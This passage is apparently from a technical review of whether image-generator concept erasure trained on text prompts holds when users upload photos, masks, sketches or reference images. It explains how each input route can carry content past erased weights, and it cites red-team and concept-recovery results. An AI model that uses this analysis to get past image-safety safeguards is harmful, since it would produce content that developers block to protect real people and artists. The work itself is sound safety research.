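# Does image-generator safety trained on text prompts hold for uploaded images, masks and reference pictures?

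## How image generators take text and pictures as input, and how they are made safe

An image generator is a computer model that produces pictures on request. In text-to-image generation, the request is only a written prompt. Many current systems also accept a photograph to change, a marked region to repaint, a rough drawing to finish or an example picture to imitate. Developers want these models to withhold some content, such as sexual images of real people, gore or close copies of a living artist's style. Much of the research on how to do this trains the model not to draw such content in response to written prompts.

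Suppose a developer trains a model until the word "airplane" no longer produces an airplane. A user then uploads a photograph of an airliner on a runway and asks for a watercolour version. The prompt doesn't mention an airplane, and no training example resembled this request. The model might still paint the airliner, or it might replace it with something else. The result depends on how the photograph enters the computation and which parts of the model the training changed. Text-side safety training is safety training whose examples specify the unwanted content through text prompts, and it is an open question how far its effects extend when the user supplies a picture.

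### From noise to picture

Most of the research concerns diffusion models, especially Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into an autoencoder, a text encoder and a denoiser. The autoencoder compresses an image $x$ into a latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, a much smaller array of numbers, and its decoder turns latents back into images. The text encoder converts the prompt into vectors $c$. The denoiser generates the image, working on latents throughout.

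To train the denoiser, developers take the latent of a captioned image, add a random amount of noise, and have the network predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$ and the caption. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step the denoiser predicts what part of the noise to remove, and after many steps a clean latent remains for the decoder.

The prompt influences the picture through the cross-attention layers of the denoiser. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes how these layers work. Each layer computes a query $q$ from each region of the half-finished picture, and a key $k_i = W_k c_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v c_i$ from each word vector $c_i$, where $W_k$ and $W_v$ are matrices of learned weights. The better a region's query matches the key for "airplane", the more of the value for "airplane" the layer adds to that region.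 In this design, $W_k$ and $W_v$ receive only text.

Other layers of the denoiser take no text. In self-attention, for example, regions of the picture exchange information with one another. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. Cross-attention contributed to the car's features only in that picture, while self-attention contributed to them in both. This is one pair of images, so it is more an illustration than a measurement, but it makes it easier to see how a model, as in the airliner case, can hold visual knowledge of a thing in layers that never receive its name.

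One more piece of machinery matters for safety training. At each step of generation, Stable Diffusion runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z_t, c) = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

This is classifier-free guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Reversing the sign of the difference pushes the picture away from the prompt, and several erasure methods train a model to match the resulting predictions.

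### What a user can supply besides words

In image-to-image generation, the user uploads a picture, usually with a prompt, and the model generates a changed version. For inpainting, the user adds a mask marking the region that the model should fill to match the rest of the picture. In sketch control, the user provides an outline and the model adds surfaces and colours; related tools accept depth maps or maps that label each region. A reference image shows a subject, a person's identity or a style that should reappear in a new picture. In instruction-based editing, the user uploads a picture and writes an instruction such as "make the sky overcast".

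Some of these inputs enter the model by new routes. For instance, the editor in *AnyEdit* (2024) has extra cross-attention layers for the picture and adds their output to that of the text layers. Edits can also spread beyond the area the user wanted to change. In comparisons of single-object edits, *LoMOE* (2024) reports that the image-to-image method SDEdit and the instruction-based editor InstructPix2Pix both tended to alter the whole image.

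Commercial products combine these functions. OpenAI added sketch-based generation to its image tool in September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. The next version, released in November, lets developers mark the exact areas to edit, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here*.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. The fine-tuning methods in Kim and Qi's survey share a general form:

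$$\min_\theta \|\Phi_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{erase}}) - \Phi_0(z_t, c_{\text{target}})\|^2.$$

Here $\Phi_0$ is the original denoiser and $\Phi_\theta$ is the edited one. Given the text vector for the unwanted concept, the edited model should behave as the original did for something harmless. Kim and Qi write that erasure prevents a concept "across all inputs", but their formal criterion requires only that a prompt naming the concept should not produce an image of it. The criterion does not specify what the model should produce from an uploaded image.

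The method called ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) has a similar gap between its aim and its training. Gandikota and colleagues begin from a goal about images:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

The more strongly the original model $\theta^*$ associates an image $x$ with the concept $c$, the less likely the edited model should be to produce it, and $\eta$ sets how much less. Taken literally, this covers every picture of an airplane, however the model arrives at it. To train towards the goal, they keep a frozen copy of the original model and run it twice on a half-denoised latent, with and without the concept's name as the prompt. They combine the two predictions with the guidance sign reversed, and train the edited model to match the result:

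$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t, c) \;\to\; (1 + \eta)\,\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t) - \eta\,\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t, c).$$

The label "old" marks the frozen copy, and "new" marks the model in training. The left-hand side contains $c$, so the objective corrects the model's prediction when the prompt is the concept's name. The model itself generates the half-denoised latents from that same name. ESD needs no photographs, which its developers reasonably present as an advantage.

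The edit's effect beyond its training prompt depends on which weights it changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, it removed the style when a prompt named him and left other artists' styles nearly unchanged. ESD-u changes the other layers, and it removed traces of Van Gogh from many styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, because nudity often appears in pictures whose prompts never mention it. Uploaded images pose a similar problem, since they can introduce a concept that the prompt doesn't name. Gandikota and colleagues also claim that users cannot circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights. Their main tests of this claim relied on text: artists' names, object classes and 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection of real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images.

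UCE (Unified Concept Editing) involves no training loop. Gandikota and colleagues solve directly for new versions of $W_k$ and $W_v$:

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2.$$

The first sum redirects the concepts in the erase list $E$, for example by giving an artist's name the value that "art" had. The second penalizes changes to the concepts in the preserve list $P$. The equation has an exact solution that takes less than a minute to compute. UCE removed 100 artists at once with little damage. FID, which measures the distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better), rose from 14.49 in the original model to 15.09. With 500 artists removed, it was 72.40. UCE edits only the two matrices, whose sole input is text, so it changes how the model responds to certain words and leaves the rest of the denoiser unchanged.

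Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, argue that such an edit may not cover other words for the same thing. A model that has lost "car" may still draw a jeep. Receler leaves the original weights in place and inserts a small network, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. The erasers add only 0.37 percent to the denoiser's parameters, and they act on visual features, after text and picture have been combined. They learn from the same reversed guidance as ESD, with two additions. A penalty confines each eraser's effect to the regions where the model's attention to the concept's name is high. An adversary also repeatedly searches for prompt vectors that bring the concept back, and the eraser then trains against them. To test the result, Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrases for each of ten object classes. One prompt for "airplane" describes a stealth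 bomber over a desert and never uses the word. This is a harder test than using the name alone, but it covers only text prompts.

Researchers still compare new work against these older methods. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) includes ESD-x and UCE among its baselines. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) retains UCE because UCE does not depend on one architecture, whereas MACE, a later method that extends it, does not work on autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece.

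### Training on preferred and rejected pictures

Preference training starts from pairs of outcomes. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) creates these pairs by having a language model write a prompt for an unsafe scene, then rewrite it to remove the unsafe element while changing as little else as possible. The image generator then generates an image from each prompt. If airplanes were the unsafe element, the pair might be a field with an airliner above it and the same field under an empty sky.

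The training method, Direct Preference Optimization, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. It rewards the model for denoising the preferred picture better than the copy does, and the rejected picture worse. Liu and colleagues apply it twice to each pair of pictures, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe prompt, and the safe picture is preferred both times. Training on the unsafe prompt teaches the model to ignore the unsafe part of a request, while training on the safe prompt keeps it faithful to ordinary requests. Their dataset has 23,690 prompts and covers 723 concepts, about seven times as many as earlier erasure methods handled. They train a separate set of small weight changes for each category of harm and then merge them, because the same object can be harmless in a kitchen and harmful in a scene of harassment, as a knife is.

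AlignGuard's training data include unsafe pictures as example outputs, and the input for each is always a text prompt. Newer reward-based work often keeps this arrangement. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) steers a model with a reward whose safe and unsafe directions come from short phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo" for the safe direction. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats concept erasure as reward optimization for flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models.

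### Refusals and filters

A unified multimodal model handles language and images within one network, so it can decline a request in writing, which Stable Diffusion cannot. Refusal training teaches it to do so with examples that pair a request with a written refusal. Because such a model can take a photograph and a sentence in the same request, refusal training can cover pictures as well as text if the developer includes pictures in the examples. Other safety methods for these models act during image generation. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) replaces the codebook, the fixed stock of visual pieces from which the model assembles an image, with a safer one, and illustrates the effect on harmful text prompts.

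Filters check a generator's inputs and outputs without changing the generator itself. In OpenAI's description of ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model checks the request before it reaches the generator. A separate safety model then examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished image. OpenAI also lists a combined analysis of upload and prompt, meant to catch edits in which the two are objectionable only together. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out such filters, which is a main reason researchers try to change the weights instead.

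| Measure | What it changes or checks | Where pictures enter |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoiser weights: cross-attention (ESD-x) or the other layers (ESD-u) | Only as half-finished latents that the model generates from the concept's name |
| UCE | The two cross-attention matrices that receive text | Nowhere |
| Receler | Small added networks after cross-attention | As in ESD |
| AlignGuard | Small weight changes to the denoiser | As generated examples of good and bad answers to prompts |
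| Refusal training | A unified model's written reply | Only if the developer includes pictures in the example requests |
| Prompt filter | The words of the request | Nowhere |
| Upload filter | The user's picture | Directly |
| Combined check | Prompt and upload together | Directly |
| Output filter | The finished image | Directly, whatever form the request took |

None of the first four measures trains on user-supplied pictures. Some erasure methods do train on images, but they came later and there are fewer of them.

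### The model and the service around it

A person who types a request into a commercial product and gets no picture usually cannot tell what stopped it. The model may have declined in writing, or the surrounding service may have blocked the request, which is called a system-level refusal. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that requests rejected "by the safety system" always succeed in ChatGPT. One complaint is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why a blocked request is poor evidence about the underlying model.

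GPT-4o's image generation, introduced in March 2025, is built into the chat model and can take images as inputs and transform them, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). OpenAI (2025) tested the system on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With only the prompt and output blocks in place, 4.5 percent of results violated policy. When the chat model could also refuse requests, that fell to 2.9 percent, but the share of acceptable requests that the system turned away rose from 5.9 to 14.4 percent.

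The figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5 show how heavily an image service can rely on filtering. OpenAI tested the service on prompts designed to produce violating images. With the higher-quality of its two models, the service showed users an unsafe picture in 1.09 percent of cases overall and 0.52 percent of cases for sexual content. It blocked 89.1 percent of the sexual-content prompts and returned a safe picture for 10.4 percent, so the 0.52 percent is a result for the whole service. Some blocks came before any image existed, so the results don't show what the generator would have drawn without them.

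Researchers switch off the outer safety layers to measure a model by itself. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, tested two recent Stable Diffusion models and five unified models this way, using 1,184 unsafe text prompts and generating ten images per prompt with each model. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, the Stable Diffusion models averaged 28 and 20 percent unsafe images, while the unified models ranged from 30 to 61 percent.

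Leng and colleagues argue against reading this as better safety in the diffusion models, because a low rate of unsafe images can simply mean that the model failed at the task. They took 50 prompts with complicated wording and wrote a harmless version of each. The two diffusion models returned garbled pictures for 66 to 80 percent of the prompts, harmless or not, while no unified model exceeded 5.5 percent. The classifier labeled nearly all the garbled pictures safe. When the researchers translated the long prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models had an unsafe-image rate of zero because they could not follow Chinese.

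### What transfer means and how to measure it

Transfer is the extent to which safety learned on one kind of input holds on another. To measure it, we compare the failure rate on uploaded pictures with the rate on text prompts. Suppose a model trained not to draw airplanes is given 100 photographs of airliners to restyle, and 80 of the results still show an airliner. If the model also draws an airplane for 75 of 100 text prompts that ask for one, the training barely worked on either input, so there was little to transfer. If it does so for only 5, the training worked on text but lost most of its effect on photographs.

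Measuring the effect of safety training also requires testing the original model. If, to use invented numbers, the original drew airplanes in 95 of 100 text requests and preserved them in 90 of 100 photographs, then training lowered the first number by 90 and the second by 10. If the original had preserved the airplane in only 12 photographs, perhaps because it garbles most edits, we could not tell from a low number after training whether the model had become safer. Leng and colleagues found this problem with Chinese prompts, and it also applies to pictures.

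The text request also has to ask for the same content as the picture request. Otherwise a gap between the two may only mean that one set of requests was milder. Researchers can usually meet all these conditions with open models. With a commercial product, they rarely have the model as it was before safety training, so the best they can do is send text and picture requests for the same result to the same service and compare the outcomes. Any gap may come from the generator or from any of the filters. OpenAI's published results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 do not allow even that comparison, because they give no separate rate for uploads. OpenAI groups "image-based requests" in a residual category with religious figures, compromising depictions of real people and attempts to get round the safeguards.

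## Why training on text prompts can miss what an uploaded image carries

A model trained not to generate airplanes from the word "airplane" can still reproduce an airliner from an uploaded photograph, because the photograph can affect the output by a route that the training left unchanged. Photographs, masks, sketches and reference images enter the computation at different points, so the argument differs for each.

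### What ESD and UCE constrain

ESD's objective corrects the denoiser's prediction for one prompt, the concept's name. If the name is "airplane", the objective doesn't specify what the denoiser should predict for "a watercolour painting" or an empty prompt. Training may still change those predictions, because the same weights produce them. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about erasure methods in general, that training prompt-dependent predictions does not explicitly constrain generation without a prompt.

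The latents used in ESD's training also differ from those of an upload. Gandikota and colleagues generate them with the model they are training, not with the frozen copy. As the erasure progresses, the prompt "airplane" should produce latents that contain less and less of an airplane. Late in training, the model may therefore be trained on few latents like those of an uploaded airliner photograph, which contain an obvious airplane.

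UCE has an exact solution, which shows more directly what the edit reaches. For a single erased concept with text vector $c$ and replacement value $v^*$, the solution that Gandikota and colleagues derive for UCE can be rearranged as

$$W = W^{\text{old}} + (v^* - W^{\text{old}}c)\,c^{\top}M^{-1}, \qquad M = cc^{\top} + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top}.$$

When a vector $u$ passes through the edited matrix, the edit shifts its output by $c^{\top}M^{-1}u$ times $v^* - W^{\text{old}}c$. The multiplier $c^{\top}M^{-1}u$ is close to 1 when $u$ is the vector for "airplane" and close to 0 when $u$ is the vector for a preserved concept, as long as the two vectors differ enough. A near-synonym of "airplane" might be partly redirected. The edit does not redirect any input that never passes through $W$.

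Both methods thus define the unwanted concept by its text vector $c$.

### Image-to-image: the upload as a starting point

Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, introduced a form of image-to-image generation that needs no extra training. Instead of starting from pure noise, SDEdit adds some noise to the user's picture and starts the denoiser partway through, at the step that matches the amount of noise. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, give the noising formula as

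$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

In Stable Diffusion, $x_0$ is the latent of the upload and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises from 1 to 1,000. It is the product of the factors $1-\beta_s$ for all steps $s$ up to $t$, and Stable Diffusion's schedule sets

$$\beta_s = \left(\sqrt{0.00085}\,(1-i) + \sqrt{0.012}\,i\right)^2, \qquad i = \frac{s-1}{999}.$$

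Multiplying the first 500 factors gives $\bar\alpha_{500} \approx 0.278$. Halfway through the schedule, then,

$$x_{500} \approx 0.527\,x_0 + 0.850\,\epsilon.$$

The noise has the larger weight, but it varies independently from one position to the next, while a fuselage extends over many positions. Stable Diffusion represents a 512-by-512-pixel image as a 64-by-64 grid of positions. If the upload has the value 1 throughout an 8-by-8 patch of that grid, averaging over the patch leaves the upload's contribution at 0.527 and shrinks the typical noise by a factor of eight, to 0.106. At that scale the upload is about five times as strong as the noise, so the airliner's shape survives, though its windows may be lost.

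The denoiser can use far weaker traces of a picture than those left at the halfway point. At step 1,000 the picture's weight is only 0.068, just over an eighth of its weight at the halfway point, yet Lin and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion had learned during training to detect the image's average brightness from what remained. Because generation starts from noise whose average is zero, the model produced pictures of medium brightness even when the prompt called for solid black.

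If the user's prompt is "a watercolour painting", only the prompt passes through the matrices that UCE edited. The airliner in the uploaded image is already in $x_t$, which the denoiser's other layers process directly. SDEdit doesn't need a prompt, because Meng and colleagues developed it on models trained with unlabelled pictures.

They also prove a limit on how far the output can move from the upload. In the version of diffusion that they analyse, the method adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a picture $x^{(g)}$ made up of $d$ numbers. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

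$$\left\|x^{(g)} - x^{\text{out}}\right\|^2 \le \sigma^2\left(C\sigma^2 + d + 2\sqrt{-d\log\delta} - 2\log\delta\right).$$

$C$ is an upper limit on the squared size of the score, which gives the direction for correcting the noisy picture. The inequality holds for any denoiser within that limit, regardless of which concepts it can draw. So if little enough noise is added, even an erased model must return something close to the upload. The numerical guarantee is weak because scores become very large near the end of denoising, which forces $C$ to be large. A small numerical distance between two pictures also doesn't establish whether a viewer would still see an airliner in both.

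### Inpainting: the visible region at every step

In SDEdit the upload enters once, at the start. In inpainting, the visible part of the picture enters again at every step. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, achieved this with ordinary denoisers that had no training on masks. After each denoising step, they assemble the next latent or picture from two parts:

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot a_{t-1} + (1-m) \odot b_{t-1}.$$

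The mask $m$ equals 1 where the upload is visible and 0 inside the hole, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. $a_{t-1}$ is the upload with fresh noise added at the current step's level, and $b_{t-1}$ is the denoiser's output. The denoiser then takes the combination as input, so its next prediction for the hole depends on the visible pixels around it.

Suppose a user masks the middle of an airliner and leaves the nose and tail visible. The prompt can be empty, and RePaint's models took no text input. The denoiser fills the gap using what it learned from pictures about what lies between a nose and a tail. In a first version of the method, Lugmayr and colleagues found that the filling matched the surroundings in texture but not in meaning. For example, a hole in a picture of a dog was filled with a patch of fur. They fixed this by repeatedly adding noise and removing it again, which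 lets the hole and its surroundings adjust to each other without any text.

Unlike UCE, ESD-u changes the layers that relate one image region to another, so a model edited with ESD-u could fill the masked gap with empty runway. The output would still contain the airplane's nose and tail, because the inpainting method copies them from the upload. A detector that examines the whole picture may report an airplane that the model didn't draw, so a fair test has to examine the area inside the mask.

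Some inpainting models take the mask and the masked picture as extra inputs. These models have their own weights, so erasing a concept from the text-to-image model doesn't change them. The developer would have to repeat the erasure on the inpainting model.

### Sketches: a second encoder

Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built ControlNet, an add-on network that makes Stable Diffusion follow a sketch, a depth map or a human pose. ControlNet freezes the original denoiser and works with a trainable copy of its encoder half. For one block $F$ of the network, the combined output is

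$$y = F(x;\Theta) + Z_2\big(F(x + Z_1(s);\,\Theta_c)\big).$$

The first term is the original block, with weights $\Theta$, acting on the features $x$ of the half-finished picture. The second is the copy, with weights $\Theta_c$, acting on the same features plus the encoded sketch $s$. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are small layers whose weights start at zero, so the add-on has no effect when training begins and cannot damage the original model. In Stable Diffusion, the copy's outputs join the main network at 13 points.

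Zhang and colleagues replaced half the prompts with empty text during training so that ControlNet would recognise objects in the sketch itself, without needing a description. Their examples include pictures generated from drawings and maps with no prompt, where only the outline indicates what the object is.

If a developer erases airplanes from the main model after someone has trained a ControlNet for it, the erasure changes the main model's weights $\Theta$, but the ControlNet's weights $\Theta_c$ still derive from the original ones. The outline of an airliner therefore passes through an encoder that the erasure did not alter. The decoder half of the denoiser is part of the edited model, though, and it has to fill in the airliner's materials and shading. Because a sketch supplies much less of the finished picture than a photograph does, an edit that weakens the decoder's ability to draw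 airplanes is more likely to show in the result.

### Reference images: a separate attention term

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, added reference images to Stable Diffusion through new attention layers. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, condenses the reference into a single vector. A small network converts that vector into four feature vectors, which play the part that word vectors play for text. Each of the 16 cross-attention layers in the denoiser then computes

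$$Z^{\text{new}} = \text{Attention}(Q, K, V) + \lambda\,\text{Attention}(Q, K', V').$$

The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt through $W_k$ and $W_v$, while $K'$ and $V'$ come from the reference image through two new matrices, $W'_k$ and $W'_v$. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reference, and setting $\lambda = 0$ restores the original model.

A toy calculation shows what happens when an edit suppresses only the text term. We measure each contribution to one region of the picture along a single direction that later layers turn into airplane features. The prompt is "airplane, field". The region gives "airplane" an attention weight of 0.7 and "field" a weight of 0.3, and their values in this direction are 1 and 0, so the text term is 0.7. The reference is a photograph of an airliner. Its four vectors have equal weights and values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so the image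 term is 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, the total before the edit is 1.3.

UCE then changes the value of "airplane" to that of "field", which is 0, so the text term falls to 0. The image term stays at 0.6, so the new total is 0.6. If the prompt had been only "field", the total would have been 0.6 both before and after the edit. The toy example leaves out the later layers, which determine whether the remaining 0.6 is enough to produce an airplane.

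The two terms are less independent in a real model than in this sum. They share the query $Q$, which the layer computes from the features of the half-finished picture. An edit to an early layer changes those features, which shifts the image term in later layers. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, including the matrix that produces $Q$, while UCE does not change that matrix.

Text-side edits affect reference images more in an older adapter design, which joins the image vectors to the word vectors and sends both through the original $W_k$ and $W_v$. UCE's change therefore also applies to the reference image, in proportion to the overlap $c^{\top}M^{-1}u$ between an image vector $u$ and the vector for "airplane". Ye and colleagues moved away from this design because matrices trained on text lost detail from the picture. Their separate image layers follow the reference more closely, but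 the reference no longer passes through the matrices that UCE edits.

Ye and colleagues trained the adapter on one version of Stable Diffusion, and it also worked unchanged on three community models fine-tuned from that version. An erased model is fine-tuned too, so the adapter will probably work on one, although they did not test this.

### Editing models: picture and text in one sequence

Newer editors often have no text-only cross-attention layers. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a Black Forest Labs model that converts the uploaded picture into tokens, small vectors that each stand for a patch, and appends them to the tokens of the picture being generated. In the early blocks, text and image tokens have separate weights, but every token can attend to every other. The model then joins the text and image sequences and processes all tokens with the same weights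 in 38 more blocks. Finally, it discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens.

Because all the tokens share one attention calculation, suppressing a word can increase the uploaded image's influence. Suppose a region of the new image gives 40 percent of its attention to the word "airplane", 40 percent to the uploaded airliner and 20 percent to other parts of the new image. An edit then cuts the word's unnormalised weight to a tenth, so the three weights become 0.04, 0.40 and 0.20. When they are rescaled to sum to 1, the upload's share rises from 40 to 62.5 percent. An edit that changed what the word contributes, but not its attention weight, would not have this effect. IP-Adapter avoids the problem because it normalises text and image attention separately.

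Batifol and colleagues define the model's task as learning $p(x \mid y, c)$, the probability of an output $x$ given an uploaded picture $y$ and an instruction $c$. Without an upload, $y$ is empty and the same network generates an image from text alone. Safety training on text prompts covers only the cases where $y$ is empty, so it leaves out editing requests, which always include a picture.

The order of training may matter too. Black Forest Labs built Kontext by taking a text-to-image model and training it further on millions of combinations of picture, instruction and result. If a developer makes the text-to-image model safe first, this second stage could preserve or weaken that safety. The company also included safety measures in Kontext's training. It names classifier-based filtering and adversarial training, intended to prevent sexual images of children and of people who did not consent.

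### Three claims that often get mixed together

Training on text prompts includes no uploaded images by definition, so the model's behaviour on uploads is unpredictable. The training may still work on them, because neural networks often generalise to inputs unlike their training examples. Receler's erasers, for instance, act on visual features after text and picture have been combined, so they do process an uploaded picture of an airliner. But they learned from prompts that name the concept, and only an experiment can show whether they act when the prompt doesn't name it. If missing examples are the problem, developers can add picture requests to the training data.

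An uploaded picture can bypass the weights that safety training edited, and you can tell from the architecture whether it does. The image term of IP-Adapter bypasses the weights that UCE edits, but SDEdit does not bypass ESD-u's changes, because every step of SDEdit runs through the layers that ESD-u changed. Where the picture does bypass the edited weights, training those weights on more prompts will not help, and the developer has to train other parts of the model.

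The claim that the upload already contains the content has different consequences, because it applies even to a model that can no longer draw airplanes at all. Such a model can still leave an uploaded airliner in place. To remove the airliner, the model would have to detect it, and a model with no representation of airplanes may be worse at that than the original. Further forgetting is therefore the wrong remedy. The developer would need to train the model to replace or refuse such content in uploads, or filter uploads before they reach the model. The claim is strongest for a photograph with little added noise and weakest for a sketch.

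| Input | Where the picture enters | Reach of a UCE-style edit | What the upload supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to change | The starting latent | The prompt only | Most of the content, less as noise increases |
| Masked picture | The visible region, at every step | The prompt only | Everything outside the mask |
| Sketch | A copied encoder | The prompt in the main model; an earlier copy keeps its old weights | The outline |
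| Reference image | A separate attention term | The text term only | A condensed summary of content and style |
| Picture in a token-based editor | Tokens beside the text tokens | Text only in early blocks; both where blocks share weights | The whole picture |

### Does text-side training have to fail?

Training on text prompts can change what a model does with an uploaded picture. A denoiser is a single function of a noisy latent and a prompt, and it uses the same weights whether the latent came from random noise or from a photograph. Any edit to layers that process the picture therefore changes the function for uploads too, so the mechanics don't support the claim that text training cannot constrain what a model does with a picture. ESD-u's erasure of Van Gogh's style also affected other artists' styles, which shows that an edit can spread beyond its training prompt, although this evidence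 covers only text requests.

It is also possible to write down what a denoiser would have to do to remove an uploaded concept. Xiang and colleagues pair a picture that contains the concept, with latent $z^{\text{src}}$, with an edited version that does not, with latent $z^{\text{ref}}$. They add noise to the first and ask which noise prediction would lead to the second. In the notation used above, the answer is

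$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z^{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Suppose one position has a value of 1 in the airliner picture and −0.5 in the version with empty sky. If the random noise there is 0.4, the noisy value at the halfway step is $0.527 \times 1 + 0.850 \times 0.4 = 0.867$. A denoiser that predicts noise of 0.4 recovers the airliner, while one that predicts $(0.867 + 0.264)/0.850 = 1.33$ produces the sky. The architecture allows a model to learn the second prediction. Xiang and colleagues trained a model to make this kind of prediction with both the original prompt and an empty one, and for Van Gogh's style it then resisted an attack that recovers erased concepts from pictures without using text. This shows that the weights can hold this kind of safety, but because the training examples were pictures, it leaves open whether prompts alone can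 teach it.

Safety training on text prompts may also carry over to uploaded images if the model represents words and images in similar ways. In FLUX.1 Kontext, most blocks process words and picture patches with the same weights. In a unified multimodal model, the word "airplane" and a photograph of one may produce similar internal activity, so either could trigger a refusal that depends on that activity. But the two representations could also be different enough that only the word triggers the refusal, and the architecture alone is not enough to tell which happens.

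Safety training on text prompts doesn't ensure that a model will handle uploads safely. The risk is probably greatest where the uploaded image bypasses the edited weights or already contains the content the training was meant to block. Early measurements on open models support this. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that erased concepts reappeared in over 90 percent of images in its hardest setting, where generation starts from learned embeddings or inverted latents.

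### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

A model edited to erase the concept "airplane" may still be able to draw airplanes, even if it responds to that prompt with a coherent picture of something else. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that diffusion models also produce coherent pictures from random letters. The paper proposes two accounts of what erasure does. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit steers generation away from the concept when the prompt calls for it, and the model may keep the ability to draw it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model less likely to produce the concept at all. The prompt may still guide the model towards an airplane, but the model produces something similar that it can still draw.

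If a method only steers the model away from a concept, then a specially fitted text vector, some visual context or extra noise during generation should be able to bring the concept back. If it destroys the model's ability to generate the concept, none of these should work, and related concepts should suffer more damage. Steering away should also produce varied pictures in place of the erased concept, like those from an empty prompt, while destruction should produce the same substitute repeatedly.

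Lu and colleagues compared seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three art styles. UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u mostly fit the avoidance explanation. Gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training objective so that the denoiser gets worse at reconstructing pictures of the concept, was the clearest case of destruction. In one test, the researchers added extra noise at every step. A classifier then detected the erased object in 21.9 percent of images for UCE, 30.7 percent for ESD-x and 27.7 percent for ESD-u, compared with 2.7 percent for gradient ascent. The researchers kept only the closest match from 24 attempts per prompt, so these figures are useful for comparing methods but overstate how often an ordinary request would fail.

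Destroying a concept also harmed the model's ability to depict others. When the researchers asked for concepts that they had not erased, the classifier recognised 75.0 percent of the UCE model's pictures but only 52.2 percent of those from gradient ascent. As expected, gradient ascent tended to replace each erased concept with the same substitute, while the two versions of ESD gave more varied pictures.

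The choice of which weights to edit doesn't seem enough to explain how ESD-u behaves. It alters the layers that process the picture, yet it mostly steers the model away from the concept. This may be because ESD-u trains a new response to the concept's name and doesn't directly train the model to lose the underlying ability. Gradient ascent also specifies the concept by prompts, but Lu and colleagues used the original model to generate 500 pictures per concept from those prompts, then trained on noisy versions of those pictures. These inputs are much more like a noised upload than ESD's later latents are. Training specified by text may therefore transfer better to uploaded images when its examples continue to contain the unwanted concept.

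Erasing a concept may steer a model away from drawing it or remove the model's ability to draw it. Uploaded images can distinguish these two effects only when the model has to construct something. In either case, a lightly noised photograph of an airliner can come back as an airliner. Given only the nose and tail, the model should be able to complete the aircraft if erasure merely steers it away, but not if it has lost the ability.

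Lu and colleagues write that this dichotomy between methods "is not absolute". One exception is the task-vector method, which fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily and then applies the resulting weight change in reverse. It resisted fitted text vectors almost as well as gradient ascent did, but the model still filled in the missing part of *Starry Night* recognisably when given the rest of the painting. STEREO, which alternates between searching for adversarial prompts and erasing the concept again, also resisted adversarial text well. However, its models reproduced erased concepts when finishing pictures that the original model had begun.

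## Experiments that start generation from a reference image

Lu and colleagues started some of their tests from pictures that the original model had half finished. Other researchers start an erased model from a complete picture of the concept it should no longer draw. They compute an inverted latent, a noisy latent from which the denoiser can rebuild the picture. SDEdit loses detail because it mixes the picture with random noise. Inversion instead uses DDIM, a sampling method without randomness, so each starting latent produces exactly one image. Photo-editing tools run DDIM backwards to find the latent for a photograph, then generate a changed version from it.

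### Text prompts against inverted latents

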